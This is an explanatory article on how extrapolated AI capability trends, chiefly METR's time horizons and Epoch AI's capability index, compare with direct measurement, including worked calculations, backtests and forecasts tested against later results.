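# Checking extrapolated trends in AI capabilities against direct measurement

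## What a capability trend is and what it means to check one

A capability trend is a regular relation between AI systems' scores on some measure and time, computing power or another input. Many forecasts about AI extrapolate such a trend, which means extending it past its data. For example, an analyst fits a line to the scores of past models and reads off its value two years from now. Researchers can also measure a capability directly by testing the system itself, or people working with it, on whatever the forecast is about. Checking a trend means writing down the value the line gives for some system, measuring that system, and comparing the two numbers.

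### The basic quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model trained with 10^25 operations took ten thousand times as much training compute as one trained with 10^21. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training compute grew by at least that factor between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the leading models of early 2025.

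Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It produces a base model, whose pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it one half has a loss of 0.69. Some writers call the same quantity log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt it as a common measure. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from a model's size, its training data or its training compute.

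A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred programming problems with automatic tests, scored by the share solved. New benchmarks are usually hard for the models available at the time, but scores climb until the benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score so close to the upper limit that their scores no longer show which is better. The researcher David Rein explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that this limit can be below 100% because some tasks contain errors. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so even a model twice as good at mathematics could gain at most two points.

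Because a single benchmark so quickly stops being useful, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which relies on different models being tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model is tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link all three. A statistical fit then places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between values are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a model at 140 is halfway between them.

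Doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Something that doubles every seven months is about 3.3 times as large after one year and nearly 11 times as large after two.

### Computing a 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa and colleagues.

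METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds, while speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people need 10, 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is about 25 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 37. Rein explains that some people take far longer than others, and one slow attempt should not dominate the estimate. For a minority of tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on expert estimates.

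Next the AI system attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task gives partial credit, the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance. They then fit an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. At t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

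For example, a hypothetical model makes 100 attempts at each of four task lengths. The best fit to its results has h = 32 minutes and β of about 0.8.

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Successes in 100 attempts | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 92 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 69 | 69% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 31 | 31% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 8 | 8% |

For the 16-minute tasks, the difference of logarithms is 5 − 4 = 1, the exponent is −0.8, and p is 1/(1 + 0.45), or 69%. None of the tasks took 32 minutes, so the 50% horizon comes from the curve between the 16-minute and 64-minute results. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of just under 10 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

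A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. AI agents usually finish much faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

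The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

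### Three kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend over time predicts how later models will score. To check the prediction directly, researchers wait for such a model and give it the same test under the same conditions. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that led the ECI when they came out, the last of them in June 2026. Extended to September, the line reaches 165 to 166. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next leading model should score nine times in ten, runs from about 162 to 171. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The forecast passed, but the test was mild because the interval is as wide as nearly eight months of progress at the fitted pace and the extrapolation covered only three months.

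To extrapolate over scale, developers train a series of small models with the same recipe, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the result of a far more expensive run with a large model. The direct measurement is the large model's actual loss or score after training. Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a family of different sizes, and expected capability within a family to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, ten times the compute added about 0.4 on average. But the slope differed between families. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the Llama 3.1 slope gives a gain of about 0.55 and the Llama 2 slope gives about 0.9.

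Extrapolation over setting applies a benchmark result to real work, and a forecaster can do it without noticing because no date or size changes. The claim is that a system that does well on tidy test problems will also do well in an office or a laboratory. Measuring this directly means giving the system real work and having the people who need the results judge them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

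Many forecasts extrapolate both into the future and from test tasks to other work. Kwa and colleagues projected when AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person a month. The projection depends on the trend continuing and on results from METR's tasks carrying over to ordinary software projects. Measuring a later model's time horizon on METR's tasks, however accurately, would test only whether the trend had continued.

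### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

An exponentially growing quantity makes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. If a horizon starts at h₀ and has doubling time T, then after a time x it is

h = h₀ · 2^(x/T), or log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + x/T

The slope is 1/T, the number of doublings per unit of time. The time until the horizon reaches a target is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by T, the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues did this calculation for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, or about 10,000 minutes. That is 257 times o1's horizon, or about eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each.

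Suppose the 39 minutes was twice the true value. Reaching the target would then take one more doubling, which delays the date by 218 days. If instead the true doubling time is twice as long, the date moves back by 4.8 years. An error in the starting level shifts the date by the same amount however far away the target is, while the shift from an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling needed.

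Smaller slope errors build up in the same way. Suppose the forecast uses a doubling time of seven months and the true one is eight. After 56 months the forecast has doubled eight times and the true value seven, so the forecast is too high by a factor of two. After 112 months it is too high by a factor of four. After the first year the gap is only about 16%, which the uncertainty in a single measurement can easily hide. On a linear scale such as the ECI, the error grows linearly. If the forecast slope is 14 points a year and the true slope is 13, the forecast is one point too high after one year and five points too high after five.

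### Why a trend can fail after a good fit

A close fit is evidence about the period the data covers. Whether the trend continues depends on its causes, which the usual method of fitting scores against dates leaves out.

A capability trend can change when its inputs change. Scores rose with time partly because developers spent more on computing every year. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six to ten months, but doubted there was capacity for many more tenfold increases within five years. Slower growth in compute would slow a capability trend even if each operation improved capabilities as much as before. AI systems that take over part of the research could speed it up. Trends in loss can change too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that loss declined steadily across OpenAI's base models until February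 2026, when the decline became about seven times steeper.

**The quantity nears a limit.** No score can pass 100%, so a benchmark score that is at 80% and has been rising 15 points a year cannot keep that pace for two more years. Limits are harder to foresee when a quantity has no obvious ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first, and levels off at 1,000 along a logistic curve. After five years it is 31, while a pure exponential would be 32, a difference too small for any realistic measurement to detect. After ten years it is 506, while the exponential would be 1,024. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau in time horizons before any sign of levelling off. Time horizons could also have to grow faster than exponentially, because a system that succeeded at least half the time on every task people can do, however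 long, would have an infinite 50% horizon.

A new training method can make a capability trend steeper. According to Epoch AI, the leading non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while the leading reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, have gained 14. The slower trend, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast based on data up to September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as the least favourable. The forecast was too low over the following year, though by their account only slightly. A new method can also cause a single jump rather than lasting faster growth. Kwa and colleagues suggested this might be true of training models to act over many steps, which may have sped up the growth of time horizons in 2024, but they thought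 a lasting speed-up was more likely.

**The measure stops tracking the ability.** The clearest case is saturation, where the ability keeps growing but the score does not. The score can also rise faster than the ability when developers optimise for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that its index can then overstate some models. A single number may also hide changes in the skills it combines. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in Lee's comparison, but on software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Time horizons are less reliable at the top of the range, where long tasks are scarce. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that new, longer tasks will follow the relation between human time and difficulty found so far.

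These failures need different fixes. If the inputs or methods have changed, the old measurements are still valid, but the trend line needs refitting. If the scores no longer track the ability, a new line through them will be wrong too, and the solution is a better test.

### What measurement cannot cover

Testing each model as it appears does not remove the need for forecasts, because many decisions concern systems that do not exist yet. Suppose that a safeguard takes a year to build and that horizons double every seven months. If a developer starts building when a test first shows the need, the leading models will have horizons more than three times as long by the time the safeguard is ready. Planning for today's ability is also a forecast, since it assumes that ability will not change.

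Testing itself depends on forecasts, because long tasks with reliable human timings take a lot of expert labour to build, and evaluators have to start before they need them. Suppose a set of tasks gives sound results for time horizons up to 16 hours, and the best model has a horizon of four hours. That horizon can double twice before it reaches the limit. If each doubling takes seven months, evaluators have 14 months to build the next set.

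## Stating the forecast so that a measurement can refute it

The best-known forecast in this field is that time horizons double every seven months. In that form, no measurement could refute it. If the next model does worse than expected, a defender can reply that some company has a better one it hasn't released, that the test was out of date, or that the trend will catch up next year. The forecaster therefore has to specify, before the result arrives, the quantity, the models that count, the date, the form of the curve, the range in which the result should fall, and the result that would count as failure. METR's trend shows why each matters, since estimates of its doubling time have ranged from three to seven months.

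### How the doubling time has changed

Kwa and colleagues first published the trend in March 2025 and later extended it to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that April. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) between GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. But o3 was clearly above the trend line. If the long-run trend had held, a deviation this large would have occurred by chance about six times in a thousand. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

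Observers disagreed about how much faster progress had become. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The same post reported that a bolder forecast had failed, since eight-hour horizons had seemed possible by then and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows four models of 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reaching their horizons one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time predicted. A model that is three months early has a horizon about 35% longer than predicted, which is a small difference next to METR's interval for GPT-5 of 68 to 281 minutes. The four models are also not independent evidence, because METR gave them largely the same tasks. If those tasks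 were easy for their length, all four measured horizons were too long.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original task suite with a larger one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Most of the drop came from the change in tasks. On the new suite, the estimated time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

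Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws on coverage by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is faster than the 131-day figure but slower than the 89-day one, so METR's successive estimates do not show a steady acceleration. The estimates also cover different periods and rely on different tasks.

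### The quantity, the models and the date

"Time horizon" is still ambiguous. METR has published estimates of 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3. A change of task suite lengthened GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, equivalent to more than four months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. A forecast should therefore name the success rate and the version of the task suite.

A forecast can also name a reference model. "Eight times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, with both models tested on the same tasks" is safer than "43 hours", because an error that doubles every human time cancels out in the ratio. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) likewise found that doubling times in METR's data changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times contained a systematic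 error as large as the usual difference between two people.

A forecast should also specify which models it covers. METR fits its trend to models that were state of the art at release. In September 2025, it measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes, below GPT-5's 138 minutes on the same suite, so that result counts in a forecast about a typical new release but not in one about the best model. A record of the best measured model can also lag behind the best model. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable systems, and its list has lacked prominent releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

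Whether the forecast counts unreleased models also matters. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, using observations it had made by September 23. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a third in those 47 days.

Kwa and colleagues date each model by the day its developer first announced it. Measurements come later, sometimes much later. A forecast for the end of 2026 should therefore cover models announced by December 31 and set a deadline for measuring them, because otherwise the forecast can stay open indefinitely.

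### Putting numbers on the curve

METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. The end of 2026 is 13 months after that release. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double 1.86 times by then, which multiplies it by 3.6 to about 19 hours. The table shows the same calculation for the other doubling times, and for early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, 4.4 months after Opus 4.5.

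| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Early April 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 8 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new suite | 11 hours | 43 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 12 hours | 65 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new suite | 15 hours | 115 hours |

The highest value is less than twice the lowest in April but six times the lowest by the end of the year, so a year-end measurement can distinguish between curves that an equally precise April measurement cannot. The 3.6-month row comes from an analysis of models released during 2026, not from a forecast, so its agreement with those models is no evidence that the rate will last.

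Each forecast also needs a range. For the 131-day curve, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which alone gives a forecast of 29 to 69 hours for the end of 2026. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is 170 to 729 minutes, which gives a forecast of 23 to 98 hours even if the doubling time is exactly right. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 20 to 110 hours, before any allowance for error in measuring the new model.

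A forecaster could now commit to the rule that the 131-day forecast has failed if the best public model announced by December 31 has a horizon below 20 hours or above 110. This is a weak test, because a result of 19 hours, the value on the seven-month curve, would only just count as failure, and 65 hours would pass. The suite METR was using in January 2026 also could not have settled the matter, since its readings are unreliable above 16 hours and every curve in the table ends the year higher than that. Forecasters would do well to check that a test can measure a value that would refute the forecast before they commit to a rule.

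### What the 2026 measurements rule out

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published horizons. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

That is strong evidence that the best horizon had risen above the 5.3 hours estimated for Opus 4.5. It is weaker evidence against seven-month doubling, because that curve's value of about 8 hours lies just below the interval and depends on an uncertain starting point. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 6 hours, seven-month doubling gives 9.3 hours in April, which is inside the interval. The measurement may also be too high. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the recorded task lengths inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for it could lower them by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from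 0 to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower the measured 16 hours to about 11, the value on the 131-day curve.

The result doesn't distinguish between the three faster curves, because their April values of 11, 12 and 15 hours all lie well within the interval. The interval also allows for much faster growth. Its upper end, 55 hours, would mean that the horizon had doubled about every six weeks since Opus 4.5.

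METR's next evaluation of a frontier model, Claude Mythos 5 in June, was even less decisive. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a little further evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. But METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks, so the tasks could not have shown that the advance was well above the trend.

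The November figures are harder to reconcile with seven-month doubling. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, the four curves gave about 14, 25, 34 and 53 hours, from slowest to fastest. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the 40 hours could be far off. But even if it were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the horizon would be about 17 hours, still above the seven-month curve's 14. Several errors in the same direction could close the gap, but a doubling time shorter than seven months since late 2025 is a more likely explanation.

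### A forecast withdrawn within weeks

On January 14, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent progress might be faster. Growth from 5.3 hours to 24 by the end of the year means doubling about every six months.

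In most respects this was a good forecast to test. It specified the quantity, the date and the tasks, and gave percentiles, so readers knew Cotra saw a 20% chance of a result above 40 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Even the 89-day curve gives less than 10 hours for that date. On March 5, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

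By the usual standard, the measurement had not refuted the forecast, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the forecast still had ten months to go. Cotra also did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few long tasks and the human times for many of those were only estimates. The individual results were more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months at this pace.

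This was a sound reason to change the forecast, but the January version should still count in any record of forecast accuracy. If forecasters could drop every prediction that began to look bad, the remaining ones would make them look more accurate than they are. Recent models were at about 40 hours in November, above the January forecast's median and close to its 80th percentile. The revised guess of more than 100 hours had not come true by then.

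### Faster than exponential, or levelling off

All the calculations so far assume an exponential curve. Two other shapes lead to very different forecasts. A hyperbolic curve has doubling times that keep shrinking, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it is at half its final height, and then levels off.

For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line. One faster-than-exponential forecast was too steep for 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a curve that put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of that year. In the 2025 forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, the commenter β-redex pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes that August. Reaching four hours would have taken more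 than three doublings in under five months. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured 50% horizon when 2026 began, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put its own at around an hour.

The general idea that doubling times will shrink has not been refuted, and one argument for it has little to do with models improving faster. Cotra observes that long projects are easier to split into parts than short tasks. Several people can usefully divide a month of software work, but not the debugging of one failing test. If an AI system can do each part and keep good records, it may be able to handle projects of almost any length. A colleague of Cotra's has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need. METR currently uses the time one person needs. On that measure, horizons could start to grow faster than exponentially even if the difficulty of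 the work kept rising at its old pace.

The scale may also explain part of the speed-up after 2023. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. On METR's new suite, the best models crossed that range between late 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.6 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes. A line fitted from 2024 onwards therefore includes a period when horizons could lengthen quickly with little gain in ability. This cannot explain fast growth in 2026, when horizons were far above 30 minutes.

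Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for levelling off in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which appeared in February. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection point at June 6, 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit puts it far in the future.

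They also offer an explanation, in which a model's horizon depends on two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability that reasoning training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves. Because the two multiply, the total can keep looking exponential while base ability levels off and reasoning is still climbing. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of such technologies with evenly spaced inflection points, the product keeps growing until the last inflection point and then flattens. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026. Growth then fades unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

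The evidence for this is thin. Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of each curve in minutes of horizon, which is 27 for the simple logistic curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. This score gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 20-minute miss on a model with a three-hour horizon adds 400 to the sum of squares, while putting GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of two seconds adds less than 0.1. METR's line minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a tenfold miss counts the same at any length, so it was bound to do worse on a score in minutes. The scores are also in-sample, since the same 15 models were used to fit and judge the curves, and the two-part model has more parameters to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say they want to show that a plateau is a plausible alternative, not to make a rigorous forecast.

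METR does not discuss this paper, but it objects to logistic fits in general because it has seen no sign of slowing and because data from the early part of a logistic curve cannot determine the curve's ceiling. The objection weakens the case for the June 2025 inflection date, but it applies equally to treating the good exponential fit as proof that no ceiling is near.

Later measurements are a better test. Ge and colleagues do not present their simple logistic curve as a forecast, but it implies a ceiling. METR had estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at its June inflection point. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at that point, which here is a little over three hours. The new task suite lengthened recent horizons by up to 55%, which could raise the ceiling to about five hours. The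 intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview begin at 5.3 and 8.5 hours, so both models are above even the raised ceiling, though only Mythos Preview is clearly above it.

The two-part model was harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. After reasoning passes its inflection point, its contribution can at most double. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon could not much more than double. Seven-month doubling from Opus 4.5 gives about 11 hours in early July, so the ceiling would be around 22 hours. The November estimate of a working week is nearly twice that. METR also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic. Neither finding comes from the tasks Ge and colleagues used, but both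 count against a plateau that began in mid-2026, though a later one remains possible.

The condition about breakthroughs also makes the two-part model hard to refute. If horizons keep growing, its defenders can say that a new breakthrough has replaced reasoning as the source of growth. To prevent this, they would have to define a breakthrough beforehand, for example as a new kind of training that gives models much longer horizons than otherwise similar models trained without it.

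## Estimating how wrong the extrapolation may be

The range of 20 to 110 hours for time horizons at the end of 2026 allowed for errors in the doubling time and the starting point, but it assumed that growth would stay exponential at a steady rate. Careful fitting can't test that assumption. Forecasters can better estimate the size of their errors by backtesting their method, which means fitting it to earlier data and scoring it on later data they held back, and by checking how similar earlier forecasts turned out.

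### How a backtest works

The forecaster picks a cut-off date, sets aside all later results, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the results set aside and records the errors. The forecaster then moves the cut-off forward and repeats the process. Suppose an index measured every six months gives scores of 100, 103, 107, 109, 113, 116, 123 and 130. The table shows the straight-line forecast of the next score at each cut-off.

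| Scores used for the fit | Forecast of the next score | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 112.5 | 113 | 0.5 too low |
| First five | 116.0 | 116 | none |
| First six | 119.2 | 123 | 3.8 too low |
| First seven | 124.6 | 130 | 5.4 too low |

A straight line fits all eight scores closely. It accounts for 96% of the variation, and its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 1.8 points. In the backtest, the same kind of line has an error of 3.3 points, and its last two forecasts were both too low. This doesn't show up in the fit to all eight scores because the late scores have already made that line steeper.

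Flexible curves make the problem worse. A curve with eight free parameters can pass exactly through all eight scores, and its forecast for the ninth could be almost anything.

Backtests have their own weaknesses. Errors in forecasts six months ahead are weak evidence of how large errors will be three years ahead, because the effect of a wrong slope grows with distance. Successive forecasts also share most of their data, so ten cut-off dates provide much less than ten independent tests. The forecaster also knows how history turned out when choosing which curves to try.

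### The trend break of 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI used backtests to check whether progress had sped up since 2023. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The curves included a single straight line, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line to which the fitting procedure could add a bend. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest was a hyperbola.

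The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI scored each curve at several distances but decided beforehand that the six-month score would count, so it could not pick the distance that gave the neatest answer. It then removed models one at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on any single model.

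On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for the cause, because at about the same time developers began to use both more computing power while models were answering and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

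WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Assuming the same acceleration in law or management would be risky.

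The winning pair of lines relies on hindsight. There were no reasoning models in June 2024, so nobody would have thought to draw a separate line for them. The backtest is good evidence that the trend broke, but it does not show that a forecaster could have predicted the break.

The line for non-reasoning models missed the later, faster trend, and by June 2026 it was 18 points below the leading model's ECI score. That error is four times the margin of about 4.5 points on either side in Epoch AI's 90% interval for September 2026. The error is larger partly because the older line ran for 21 months, while the interval covered three. But Epoch AI's interval also depends on the assumption that the faster trend would last.

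### Predicting a benchmark score from a release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods of predicting a benchmark score. Each starts from a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods go directly to the score along an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, and then convert it into a benchmark score:

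z = c·x + d, then y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(e₁·z + f)))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is general ability, y is the benchmark score, and c, d, e₁ and f are fitted parameters. The researchers tried two measures of z. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

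They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it only to the earlier groups. The table gives the average error in percentage points over six benchmarks, for models that were leading when they came out.

| Path to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
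| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates did better than compute on both two-step paths, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best path, from date to Elo to score, for their forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 9.5 points implies a 90% interval of about 16 points on either side. Even that may be too narrow, because few leading models were available for testing, and because the six benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning while the forecasts concerned agents that carry out long tasks.

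One of those forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The forecast for early 2026 was about 55% for models in a simple setup and about 85% for models in the best available one. (The paper's abstract gives 54% and 87%.) The paper warned that its method ignored the new practice of spending more computing power on each answer, so the forecasts might be too low. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, so the higher forecast was about four points too high. That difference is well within the backtest error, although contamination of the benchmark makes the measured score uncertain too.

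The 80.9% result does not test the 55% forecast, because the forecast assumed the researchers' own simple setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in that setup, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. A forecaster who didn't specify the setup could therefore be off by 29 points even if they were right about progress.

### A compute trend that overshot

The largest extrapolation failure on record concerns training compute, an input to AI capabilities. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The trend began with AlexNet, an image-recognition model that took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. It ended with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017, which took 300,000 times as many, or about 1.5 × 10^23.

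GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 570,000-fold by then, to 8.5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, so the extrapolation was about 4,000 times too high. Compute had actually grown about 130-fold, or one doubling every nine months. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, the same extrapolation is about 10,000 times too high.

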